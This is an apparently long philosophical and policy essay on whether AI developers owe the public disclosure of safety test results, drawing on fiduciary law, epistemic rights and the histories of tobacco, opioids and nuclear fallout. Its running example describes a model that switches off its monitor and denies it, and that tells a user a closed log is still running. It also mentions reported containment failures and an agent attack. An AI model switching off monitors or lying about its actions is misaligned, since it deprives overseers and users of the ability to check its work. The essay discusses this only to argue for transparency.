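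A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, a party bound to use entrusted power or knowledge loyally for another's benefit. US law also treats lawyers, doctors, company directors and money managers as fiduciaries. *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) describes their two central duties. Loyalty requires them to serve the beneficiary's interests instead of their own, and care requires competence and reasonable diligence. Depending on the context, either duty can include sharing relevant information accurately.

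### What people entrust to a developer

The legal scholar Tamar Frankel proposed that all fiduciary relationships have four elements, which Boine quotes:

1. The fiduciary offers a service, typically one that is socially desirable and requires expertise.
2. To perform it, the fiduciary needs property or power that somebody entrusts to them.
3. Entrusting it is risky.
4. The people who entrust it would find it too costly to monitor the fiduciary's work.

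The bookkeeper's case has all four elements. She pays for a service that only experts could build, gives the model access to her clients' accounts, could lose those clients if it misbehaves, and cannot inspect how it works.

The farmer's position matches the fourth element of Frankel's test, since he would need the developer's logs and the training to read them. He also faces a risk, though not from entrusting the developer with anything. The developer may say that useful AI is a service to everyone, but the farmer never asked for it. Society's permission to train such models does not entrust developers with power on his behalf, just as a town's permission to drive does not make every driver a trustee for pedestrians. The developer is therefore plausibly the bookkeeper's fiduciary but not the farmer's.

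### Dependence without an agreement

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) that we acquire special responsibilities to the extent that other people are especially vulnerable to our choices, even if we never agreed to take them on. *The Stranger Ethic*, an online course text, recounts his example of a badly injured man who tells the only person nearby to call an ambulance. She has to call it even though she never agreed to help him. On this view, doctors and parents have stronger duties than strangers because their patients and children depend on them more. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same course, quotes the claim that such responsibilities "precede and constrain any bargain" between the parties.

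For Goodin, vulnerability is always to particular people and particular dangers. *The Vulnerability Principle*, another of the course texts, quotes his remark that "your special ability to help" is what imposes a duty on you in particular. The farmer is vulnerable to this developer in particular because it controls the model and has the only logs.

Goodin (1988) later gave a further reason for holding particular parties responsible. In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, he treats many special responsibilities as a way of dividing up duties that everyone has. If everyone has some duty to prevent a catastrophe, it makes sense to assign reporting the 12 incidents to the company that recorded them. If that company fails, someone else has to take over, just as other states have a duty to help refugees whose own state does not protect them.

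But dependence does not always create a duty of loyalty. A man who will be heartbroken if his girlfriend refuses to marry him is very vulnerable to her decision, but she owes him only honesty and kindness, and may decide for her own sake. The injured man's rescuer must call the ambulance, but she doesn't have to manage his savings or put his interests before hers afterward. Goodin's argument gives the farmer a strong claim to protection from the model, and to a warning if one would protect him. It does not establish that the developer must act for his benefit more generally, as a trustee would.

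### Information fiduciaries

In the 2010s the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter as "information fiduciaries" of their users. Users depend on these companies for services, know much less than the companies do, and cannot easily check what the companies are doing. Balkin argued that the companies should therefore owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, like those doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill to impose similar duties.

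In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) object that the idea promises too much and could displace stronger regulation. Their main legal worry is divided loyalty, because Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. In *Symposium*, their summary of the article, they add that Facebook provides access to a communications network, whereas a doctor exercises professional judgement about each patient. They also think the remedy is too small, because much of the harm comes from Facebook's advertising business and market dominance, and a duty to handle data loyally would leave both in place.

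Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that the conflict with shareholders is illusory. Corporate law in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to pursue profit within the law. If the law gave companies duties to their users, directors would have to make sure the companies met them, and a director who deliberately ignored them could be liable even if doing so raised profits. Tuch adds that a company's self-interest is no reason to exempt it, since fiduciary duties are most useful where people are tempted to serve themselves. Financial firms have long worked under such duties despite similar conflicts.

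Tuch has the stronger argument about shareholders, but only where the duty to users is legally binding. The reply does much less to support a director who wants to publish the 12 incidents as a matter of conscience, at a cost of $50 million in contracts. It also leaves most of Khan and Pozen's point about the size of the remedy unanswered. A developer could be loyal to the bookkeeper, never selling her data or steering her towards its other products, and still build a model that endangers the farmer.

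### Fiduciaries for the users of AI

Two proposals from 2026 apply fiduciary duties to AI systems more directly. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks argues that Balkin's idea never took hold in law because digital platforms lack a defined purpose, meaningful delegation from users and the kind of vulnerability that comes from trust. AI systems sold as advisers, therapists or companions have these features. Under this proposal, whether a duty exists would depend on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. The company deploying the system could not use its terms of service to escape the duty.

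Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, are concerned with AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Their example is an agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its developer without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones. They would require developers and deployers to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
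- not steer users towards their own products against the users' interests
- get informed consent before using the data for anything except the user's instructions
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

They think disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough, because people also need the time and skill to assess it and an alternative if they dislike what they learn.

The two proposals differ over how the duty would become law. Marks thinks courts can recognise it now, case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose it on developers without legislation or regulation, because the law of agency requires the person giving instructions to have direct control over the agent.

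Both proposals concern users. For Marks, the duties come from a specific deployment, and the company does not owe them to its users at large, let alone to strangers. Genasci Smith and colleagues call their proposal narrow and would apply it only within the task a user has delegated. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, likewise wants conversational agents to meet a fiduciary standard towards the people who talk to them. Boine also counts as beneficiaries people who don't know that companies are using AI on them. This would include a patient whose doctor consults a model, but not the farmer.

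Kahl (2025), in *Redefining democracy for the age of AI*, makes a claim broad enough to cover the farmer. He calls AI developers "epistemic fiduciaries", meaning fiduciaries for what people know, with duties of candour, care, impartiality and accessibility. In this minority proposal, Kahl is mainly concerned that people's knowledge increasingly depends on opaque AI systems, and he would redesign democratic institutions in response. His conclusion would help the farmer, but his reason for it fits the farmer's case badly, because the farmer is complaining about a danger to his life and would do so even if he got all his information from the radio.

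### OpenAI's duty to humanity

A company can also volunteer to be a fiduciary. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to attract investors. It later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware intervened, it settled on a different restructuring, completed in October 2025. The nonprofit kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit.

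The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the promise more precise. The nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to its "public beneficiaries" and to its mission, which is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. For safety decisions at least, this largely answers Khan and Pozen's worry about divided loyalty, because the company's founding document sets the order of priority.

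The farmer is one of the beneficiaries, but he cannot enforce the duty. Delaware News' press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could bind a company. If no individual can demand anything under it, it is more like a duty to give to charity than like Ana's duty to return Ben's book. However, a duty can be owed to people who depend on someone else to enforce it, such as the six-year-old nephew, who can't sue the solicitor by himself.

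Another doubt is whether anyone relied on the promise. For Goodin, as *Promises and Contracts* explains, a promise binds because the other person comes to depend on it and so becomes vulnerable to betrayal. The farmer has never heard of the Charter, so he or she has not relied on it. But the California Attorney General, acting on behalf of the people of California, expressly relied on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to object to the restructuring. The Attorney General gave up the chance to block the transaction in return for safety commitments, and so relied on them in much the way Goodin describes. For Californians at least, the promise is therefore more than an aspiration.

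The record since then is mixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, reports testimony that the safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. The coalition could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier containment failures before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California has since sued over the attack, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies whether or not they have made promises to humanity.

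In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, but does not mention a fiduciary duty. This would be a generous promise from an ordinary company. Trustees have less freedom, because they cannot fulfil their duty to a beneficiary by announcing that they will serve the beneficiary less.

### One trustee for eight billion people

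Fiduciaries normally avoid serving people whose interests conflict. A lawyer, for example, may not represent both sides in a divorce. Trustees are a partial exception. Suppose a man's will gives his widow the income from his investments and leaves whatever remains at her death to his children. She would prefer investments that pay a high income now, and they would prefer ones that grow. The trustee has to be impartial between them, and this is easier because the will specifies what each is to get.

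A trustee for humanity has no such will to consult. Suppose that releasing a new model a year early would save 10,000 people with a disease it can help to cure, but carries a 0.1% chance of killing a million. That is 1,000 expected deaths, so a trustee who adds up lives would release the model. If the chance were 2%, there would be 20,000 expected deaths, and the same trustee would wait. Another trustee might refuse even at 0.1%, on the grounds that nobody may impose such a risk on healthy people in order to cure others. OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity does not determine which trustee is right. A company that calls itself everyone's trustee could defend almost any release by pointing to the people who gain from it.

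Conflicts over disclosure are less severe. The patients and the farmer disagree about the release, but both can argue their case better if they know about the 12 incidents. An investor who wants to sell her shares before the news gets out benefits from silence, but a trustee may not help one beneficiary profit from another's ignorance. The developer also could not tell its largest investors first and the farmer a month later. Disclosure does create a real conflict when the information itself could help someone do harm, as the full transcripts might, and a trustee may then withhold the dangerous part for everyone's sake. A developer could therefore much more plausibly be everyone's trustee for information about hazards than for decisions about which risks to take.

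### Telling people before they ask

Trusteeship would strengthen a duty to disclose most directly because fiduciaries often have to volunteer information. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a 1928 New York case that Latsonas discusses, two men had invested together in the lease of a building. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable one, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon should have disclosed the opportunity even though Meinhard had not asked. What Salmon withheld was good news, like the news that grain ships were on their way to Rhodes. If the Rhodians had hired Cicero's merchant to buy grain for them, he could not have kept quiet about the ships and sold them his own cargo at the famine price. He would have this duty because he was working for them, even though he would know no more than he does in Cicero's example.

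A fiduciary must also disclose conflicts of interest. Beneficiaries would read the range from 0.1% to 2% differently if they knew that most of the lowest estimates came from staff whose bonuses depended on the release. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, reports that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit also has a stake in the company, which Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*, so even a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board oversees a charity that becomes richer when the company does well. Beneficiaries need facts like these to judge a reassuring statement about risk, although these facts do not prove that any decision was disloyal.

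A trustee also has to act on what they know. If the solicitor learns that the bank holding the nephew's savings is about to fail, the solicitor must move the money, not just send him a letter. A developer acting as a trustee would have to do more than publish the count of 12, just as the builder of the cracked bridge had to do more than put up a sign.

A drawback of trusteeship is that a developer acting for the public's good might conclude, as Clara's doctor did, that the public would be happier not knowing. But the law imposes fiduciary duties partly because beneficiaries cannot easily monitor the fiduciary. Letting trustees choose which of their own failures to report would make monitoring even harder, so the argument for trusteeship cannot justify that choice. A company might also treat the title of trustee as permission to take charge. The nephew's aunt chose the solicitor, and a court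 can remove a solicitor who behaves badly, but the farmer did not choose the developer and has no way to dismiss it.

### The bookkeeper's agent and the farmer's trustee

Suppose the bookkeeper lets the earlier model file her clients' tax returns without checking each one herself. *Designing Loyalty* proposes a duty of loyalty that the developer would owe her because she has delegated a task to the model. None of the brief's four requirements is about test results, but Genasci Smith and colleagues base the first partly on an agent's existing duty to disclose facts material to the relationship. If the earlier model also switches off monitors, that fact is plainly material.

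What the developer owes the farmer depends on whether it has promised him anything. If it has not, he is entitled to protection under Goodin's argument, which the developer may be able to provide by repairing the model without telling him. If it has made a commitment like OpenAI's, he is a beneficiary, and the developer should tell him about the 12 incidents, the staff's estimates and what the company stands to earn from the release before he asks. It should also give the test results to whoever can act for him, such as a safety committee with the power to halt the release, which can do little to protect him without them.

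## The right to know and epistemic injustice

The nephew who asks the solicitor what happened to his savings has a right to know. People claim similar rights to know how much interest a bank charges on a credit card or whether a baker's cake contains peanuts. *Systematic epistemic rights violations in the media* (Watson, 2018) calls these epistemic rights, meaning rights concerning information, knowledge, understanding or truth. If the public has such a right to evidence about AI hazards, developers owe the public that evidence even if they are not trustees.

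### The parts of a right to know

Watson borrows a scheme from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Suppose a doctor has tested a woman for diabetes. Her right to know her blood-sugar level has four parts:

- a privilege: she does nothing wrong by finding out
- a claim: the doctor has a duty to tell her, and not to misinform her
- a power: she can waive the claim if she would rather not know
- an immunity: the doctor cannot cancel or change her claim

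A claim, such as Ben's right to get his book back from Ana, is the kind of right that matters most for disclosure. A journalist who correctly guesses that there were 12 incidents has a privilege to know the number, but that privilege does not oblige the developer to confirm it.

Watson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it in a 2021 book, which *Epistemic rights violations and epistemic injustice* (McGlynn, 2023) discusses in detail. Someone violates a right by disregarding, without justification, the duties that come with it. Grabbing a man's phone and throwing it into a river infringes his property rights, but if he was about to phone a hospital with a bomb hoax, the act may be justified and so not violate them. Similarly, a developer that keeps test results secret infringes any right that people have to know them, but violates that right only if it lacks a good enough reason.

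The account is less informative about who has which rights. In her book, Watson bases rights on the value people have as persons, whether or not those rights improve their lives. This is close to the Kantian view of respect. But McGlynn points out that this doesn't explain why one person has a particular epistemic right that another lacks. The patient's neighbour is as valuable a person as the patient, but has no right to know her blood-sugar level. Watson says in an earlier article that epistemic rights often, and perhaps always, derive from other moral rights. If so, the claim that the farmer has a right to know needs further support, such as the danger to his life. Calling it a right makes clear that the developer owes him the information, so he can demand it or waive his right to it.

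### Purdue Pharma and OxyContin

In May 2007 an affiliate of the drug company Purdue Pharma and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the opioid painkiller OxyContin. They had to pay $634 million in fines. In *With the intent to defraud or mislead*, Watson (2021) uses the case to show how many separate duties a right to know can involve.

Purdue trained its sales staff to tell doctors that the risk of addiction was "less than one percent", when it was much higher. It also advertised that patients needed OxyContin only every twelve hours instead of every eight. An early study in Puerto Rico found that about half the patients needed another dose sooner, but Purdue never published it. Patients whose dose wore off early could suffer withdrawal, including an intense craving for the drug.

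Watson thinks Purdue also had duties to take in information and to look for it. The company ignored warnings from doctors, the US Food and Drug Administration and its own sales staff. It ran no studies of dosing every eight hours, which could have taken away its advantage over competitors. Watson also accuses Purdue of abusing its "perceived epistemic authority". Doctors reasonably assumed that a large drug company knew its own product, and patients reasonably believed their doctors, so Purdue's false claims spread to people who had never spoken to its sales staff.

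The developer in the example case did better than Purdue in one respect, because it ran the 1,000 tasks. But if it withholds the 12 incidents, it treats them as Purdue treated the Puerto Rican study. Claiming that it tests its models extensively would make this worse, because people would trust the developer for the same reason that doctors trusted Purdue.

The comparison works best for the bookkeeper, who relies on the company's product as patients relied on Purdue's drug. Purdue had duties to patients because it sold the drug for them to take, so the case alone does not show that a company has the same duties to a bystander like the farmer.

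### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. She concentrates on two forms, testimonial and hermeneutical injustice.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a speaker receives less credibility than they should because the hearer is prejudiced. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, illustrates it with Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is on trial for rape. His lawyer proves that he could not have caused the girl's injuries, but the all-white jury disbelieves Robinson and convicts him. In central cases like this, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity and also exposes them to other injustices, such as legal and economic ones. If an ethicist gives too little weight to a man's views on ethics because a website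 led her to think he was a medic, she has made an honest mistake and has not done him an injustice.

Hermeneutical injustice concerns what people can make understood. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept touching her against her will. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. When an official asked why she had left, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and he turned down her claim for unemployment insurance. Clanchy (2023), in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, sets out the conditions that Fricker's account requires:

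1. A person has an interest in making something about themselves intelligible to someone.
2. A gap in the shared stock of concepts prevents this.
3. The gap results from some group's exclusion from, or subordination in, the practices that create and spread concepts, such as journalism, politics and law.
4. The person belongs to that group.

Clanchy would drop the fourth condition, because a gap that results from one group's exclusion can also harm people outside the group.

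Keeping the 12 incidents secret is neither of Fricker's two kinds of epistemic injustice. The farmer has not told the developer anything, so the developer cannot have given his word too little credit. He also lacks a fact rather than a concept, since he would understand a sentence about a model switching off its monitor. McGlynn gives the similar example of an overworked doctor who fails to pass on information about a patient's health. The doctor can violate the patient's right to know without being prejudiced or insulting the patient as a knower. McGlynn concludes that Fricker's two injustices always violate epistemic rights, but that people can violate these rights without committing either injustice.

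Secrecy fits better under what Watson calls informational injustice, an unfair distribution of information or of opportunities to get it. McGlynn thinks it fairly clear that violations of epistemic rights involve this kind of injustice, and notes that Fricker has come to take it more seriously. We still have to say what makes a distribution unfair, since it isn't unfair that a woman knows more about her diary than her neighbours do. But the developer's staff, who have heard about the 12 incidents, can keep the earlier model away from their own bank accounts, while the bookkeeper still gives it access to her clients' accounts. This seems unfair because she bears a risk that they know how to avoid.

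### Who chooses the questions

So far, talk of epistemic injustice adds little to the complaint that the company is withholding something. A stronger argument starts from the company's control over which questions anyone asks. Suppose the model switched off its monitor and denied it in 12 tasks, and in 31 others switched it off but admitted it when the testers asked. The company counts only the denials and publishes the figure of 12. That figure is accurate, but it gives a rate of 1.2%, while counting every time the model switched off the monitor gives 4.3%.

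Anyone with all 1,000 transcripts could redo the count, but the transcripts do not show what the model would have done in tasks nobody gave it. Similarly, publishing the Puerto Rican study would not have shown doctors how well OxyContin worked when patients took it every eight hours.

Developers have a lot of this control. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes substantial differences between the policies companies have written for themselves. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing only on catastrophic risk, while xAI and Magic rely more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks. According to AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, AI firms do a large fraction of all AI safety research and have become increasingly opaque about the results. *Smokescreen* also cites a 2022 study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any negative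 potential of the technology. That study is several years old and was not limited to safety research, so it is weak evidence of what developers test today, but it shows that a research field can largely ignore a question that matters to outsiders.

A company's choice of words can also affect what people notice. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that a distorting concept can do as much harm as a missing one. Falbo discusses Brock Turner, a Stanford swimmer convicted of sexually assaulting Chanel Miller. Everyone had the concept of a rapist, but some of Turner's supporters would not apply it to him because they saw him as a "golden boy" and thought of rapists as monsters. A developer that filed its 12 incidents under "monitoring outages" might similarly keep a regulator from asking whether the model had deceived anyone. This would extend Falbo's idea from concepts that oppress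 people to one that is merely misleading.

The bookkeeper could have an experience more like Carmita Wood's. Suppose the earlier model keeps closing the log of its changes to her accounts and telling her that the log is still running. She tries to report this, but the company's complaint form offers only "wrong answer", "offensive content" and "other". She chooses "other", and nobody follows up. She has an interest in making her experience understood, the categories do not fit it, and users had no say in choosing them. This nearly meets Fricker's conditions, although the gap is in one company's form rather than in the concepts available to society as a whole.

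Outsiders may also struggle to be believed. Suppose a statistician who has never seen a company's logs warns that its new model probably deceives people, and the company replies that she has not seen the logs. She does have less evidence, and Fricker thinks hearers should match credibility to evidence, so the reply is not prejudiced. But the company is in a poor position to hold her lack of evidence against her, because it is keeping the logs from her.

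If the company had run only 50 tasks, she could have pointed out that this was too few to rule out a rate of 1.2%. The company would treat her less fairly if it dismissed this point too because she was an outsider, since the argument needs only arithmetic. Fricker discusses a similar case, in which a journal's referees are prejudiced against a research method and so give too little credit to anyone who uses it. She calls this an incidental testimonial injustice, which can ruin a career but does not make its victims vulnerable in every part of life the way racism does.

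### What tobacco, drug and chemical companies did

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) draw on the long history of companies controlling evidence in the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that can make AI risks harder to manage. Companies can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, and avoid acknowledging risks.

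Purdue provides examples from the drug industry. The economist Talbot Page worried about what research is done on chemicals of uncertain toxicity. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a December 1953 meeting where US cigarette executives decided to ask for more evidence rather than directly fight the scientific findings about smoking.

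| Practice | Example from another industry | What the developer in the example case could do |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing research | Purdue ran no studies of eight-hour dosing | Stop running tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour |
| Controlling who sees results | Purdue did not publish the Puerto Rican study | Keep the 12 transcripts from the regulator |
| Shaping trust in evidence | Cigarette companies said that more research was needed | Say that tests designed to provoke misbehaviour prove nothing |
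| Avoiding acknowledgement | Purdue disregarded warnings from doctors and its own sales staff | Record the incidents as ordinary software faults |

These precedents show what companies can do when evidence threatens their profits, but not how often AI developers do it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers found 27 patterns of corporate influence, including attempts to control the narrative, in news articles about large AI events. News coverage can show that such practices occur, but it is a poor guide to their frequency.

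AlgorithmWatch thinks that AI executives have departed from the tobacco strategy and that their talk of existential risk serves the industry. A company could influence the debate by playing up a danger as well as by playing it down. If everyone is discussing extinction, for instance, fewer people may ask about mistakes in the bookkeeper's tax returns. Warnings of catastrophe may still be true, but this is a reason not to let companies decide which risks deserve attention.

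*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the history of tobacco that transparency alone is insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the tobacco companies knew, but only after smoking had devastated public health. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to assess whether companies' reported safety measures reduce the main risks. Outsiders therefore need both the right to read a company's account and some way to check it.

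Ezell and Bucknall suggest seven kinds of policy:

- improving scientific oversight
- changing rules on liability and immunity
- moving risk assessment outside the company
- limiting confidentiality protections
- protecting whistleblowers and others who report risks
- expanding legal privileges
- requiring companies to carry out experiments

Several of these would change who produces the evidence, which a simple duty to publish would leave to the company.

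### Billions of outsiders

Fricker's central cases involve people who belong to groups with little power, but almost everyone is ignorant of the 12 incidents, including presidents, billionaires and professors of computer science. The developer is not keeping the incidents from them because of their race, gender or class. This is a good objection to calling secrecy a systematic epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense, but a weaker objection to a complaint about unfair distribution. A king who hid a plague from all his subjects would treat them unfairly even if they had nothing else in common. Outsiders also differ in what they can do about their ignorance. A president can summon the company's chief executive, and a bank that spends millions on the model may be able to negotiate for test results, but the farmer can do neither.

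When a developer withholds a single test result, calling this "epistemic injustice" adds little to saying that it withheld information. But suppose the developer published every transcript and estimate it had, and still let nobody else test the model. A researcher who wondered whether the model switches off monitors more often when users write in Swahili could not find out unless the company took an interest in her question. She would still have a complaint, although the developer was no longer withholding information and more disclosure would not help her.

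Rights to know can also conflict with legitimate secrets. Brown and Chan (2025), in *Santa, socials, and secrets*, test Watson's framework on a famous problem in legal ethics, the buried bodies case. In 1973 a man accused of murder in New York State told his lawyers where he had hidden the bodies of two other victims. The lawyers kept this secret for months while the victims' parents searched for their daughters. The parents had a strong claim to know, but clients could not speak freely to their lawyers if lawyers passed on what they heard.

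In Watson's terms, the lawyers infringed the parents' right without violating it if their professional duty justified the silence. The developer has a weaker excuse, because it would mainly be protecting itself and the danger from its model is still to come. The lawyers were protecting a client's defence and could no longer save the two women.

Some of the developer's secrets do protect other people. If the testers had built some of the 1,000 tasks from real customers' files, publishing the transcripts could expose those customers' finances. Watson also counts the right to protection of personal data as an epistemic right, so two epistemic rights would conflict. The company could usually resolve this by removing the names and figures.

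It is harder to say how much openness epistemic rights require overall. Brown and Chan find that Watson's framework is compatible with contrasting transparency requirements for social media platforms. The same is probably true of requirements for AI developers. A right to know puts the burden on the company to justify its secrecy, but it does not determine which justifications are good enough.

### A share in the questions

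*Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (Hantula, 2026), published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, presents a framework that applies epistemic rights to AI development. It lists equal access to relevant and truthful information, opportunities to gain the skills to understand that information, participation in debate and decisions about AI, and freedom from manipulation. The right to participate covers the direction of AI development as well as its effects, so it goes beyond a right to receive whatever facts a company has collected.

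Fricker's *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?* (2013) connects epistemic injustice to a loss of freedom. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's view, people are free only if they can contest interference in their lives. Fricker argues that testimonial or hermeneutical injustice can prevent them from getting a proper hearing, because others find them less credible or less intelligible than they should. A developer's critics could be in this position if the company accepted only objections that used its own tests and categories.

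In the example case, the bookkeeper has a claim to know about the 12 incidents, and also to be taken seriously when she reports that the earlier model has closed a log. The company should let her describe what happened in her own words, have someone investigate it, and add a category if other users report the same thing.

Besides reading the 12 transcripts, the evaluator needs to see how the company defined an incident and look through the other 988 tasks for behaviour that the definition left out. It should also be able to run tests that the company did not think of or would rather avoid, and describe the results in its own terms. The statistician and the researcher with the question about Swahili have a similar claim, although the developer may refuse access to people who would misuse the model.

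The farmer cannot design a test, but he may have a question that nobody at the company has asked, such as whether the model could disable the electricity supply that his milking machines depend on. A farmers' union could put the question to the developer or the evaluator. No company could run every test the public might suggest, so he is not entitled to an answer to every question. But the developer could reserve, say, 100 of its next 1,000 test tasks for outsiders' proposals and let an independent panel choose among them. If the developer rejected the panel's choice because the test would be dangerous to run, it should explain the danger.

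## Disclosure as a condition of democratic decision

An independent panel that chose 100 of the developer's test tasks would have a say in what the company investigates, but not in whether it releases the model. Many people think citizens should make decisions of this second kind, directly or through elected representatives. This view supports a different argument for disclosure.

Suppose two of the developer's staff both put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%. One would release the model because it could speed up medical research. The other would not, because she thinks no medicine is worth that chance. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because how much danger is worth accepting, and for what benefit, is a question of values. The argument for disclosure is that if everyone shares the danger, citizens should settle this question together, as they settle how much to spend on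 flood defences. They need the facts to do so sensibly, so the developer must release those that only it has.

Unlike the requirement of informed consent, this argument gives nobody a veto. If the developer hides the 12 incidents, the farmer's complaint is that he and everyone else had to decide without relevant evidence.

*Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) describes how Britain's Parliament used to jail printers who reported its debates. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that such secrecy made people elect their representatives "without knowing why". Bruno observes that people now usually defend openness by its results, such as better government, and argues that a duty of openness can also come from self-government itself. On this view, an AI developer owes a citizen what it knows about risk even if that citizen's vote won't change the outcome.

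### Dahl on guardianship

Guardianship is the view that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should govern. Plato defended it in the *Republic*, where philosophers rule as kings. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) tests the idea on nuclear weapons, where experts seem to have the best claim to decide. Few subjects are as complex, and no other decisions could affect so many people.

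Dahl thinks that guardians would need moral understanding as well as technical knowledge, and that technical training does not provide that understanding. An engineer who knows how to destroy a city has no special insight into whether it would be right to do so in revenge for the destruction of their own country's cities.

Uncertainty reduces the experts' advantage further. Dahl compares two strategies for avoiding nuclear war. The first has a good chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually everyone in the United States. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill only about a quarter of the population. Suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. The expected death toll is then about a tenth of the population under either strategy, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The choice depends on how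 much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose a quarter, and Dahl thinks no expert has the answer.

Experts also make practical mistakes. When the US put several warheads on each of its missiles, critics relying on common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting a return to single warheads. The example does not show, however, that voters would have made a better decision.

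Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, argues against Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. Some people are surely better at reading the 12 transcripts. But a defender of guardianship also has to explain how to find the right people, keep them honest and remove them if they fail, and Dahl argues that nobody has managed this. A developer's executives got their jobs because they could build and run a company, which is a different test from fitness to govern.

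Dahl accepts that citizens need experts, but he distinguishes delegating authority, which people can take back, from surrendering it for good. Citizens could delegate decisions about AI releases to a regulator, or even to developers. But they would need to know how these experts had used that authority to judge when to take it back, so delegation requires disclosure too.

### Fallout and the baby teeth

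Dahl had worried about atomic policy for decades. In 1953, he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in this area (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Over the next ten years, a dispute about fallout, the radioactive material that falls to earth after a nuclear explosion, tested whether democratic processes could work there.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) developed nuclear weapons and also held much of the evidence about their fallout. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) describes Project Sunshine, a secret programme that collected more than 1,500 samples of human tissue, many of them from dead children whose parents had not agreed. In November 1954, after six hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific, the AEC's director of biology and medicine told an advisory committee that radioactive iodine from the tests had reached thyroids all over the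 United States. He also cautioned against using milk from heavily contaminated areas.

According to History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* (2021), officials played down the danger of nuclear tests to the public while intelligence agencies and congressional committees investigated critics of the tests. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wrote in *Life* magazine that radiation from the tests might even be helpful.

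Earl Ubell, science editor of the *New York Herald Tribune*, recognised that this involved a question of values. In a late-1950s television discussion, now in the WGBH archive, he pointed out that about 100 American soldiers died in accidents each year and that the country's leaders thought having an army was worth those deaths. He believed they had made the same kind of decision about deaths from fallout, but "perhaps not openly".

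Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis, thought scientists had no special right to make that decision and should give citizens the facts in plain language so that citizens could make it themselves. In spring 1958 he helped found the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other local people. Friedlander, in *From Alamogordo to the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, quotes its aim of spreading information "which the public requires" to understand nuclear war, weapons tests and civilian nuclear energy.

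In a 1997 interview quoted in The Nation's *Remembering Barry Commoner*, Commoner charitably attributed the AEC's conduct to its scientists' narrow focus on weapons, which he said had kept them from noticing that children drink milk and that iodine collects in their thyroids. This may explain some of the AEC's early mistakes, but the director's warning shows that at least some people there had noticed both by the end of 1954.

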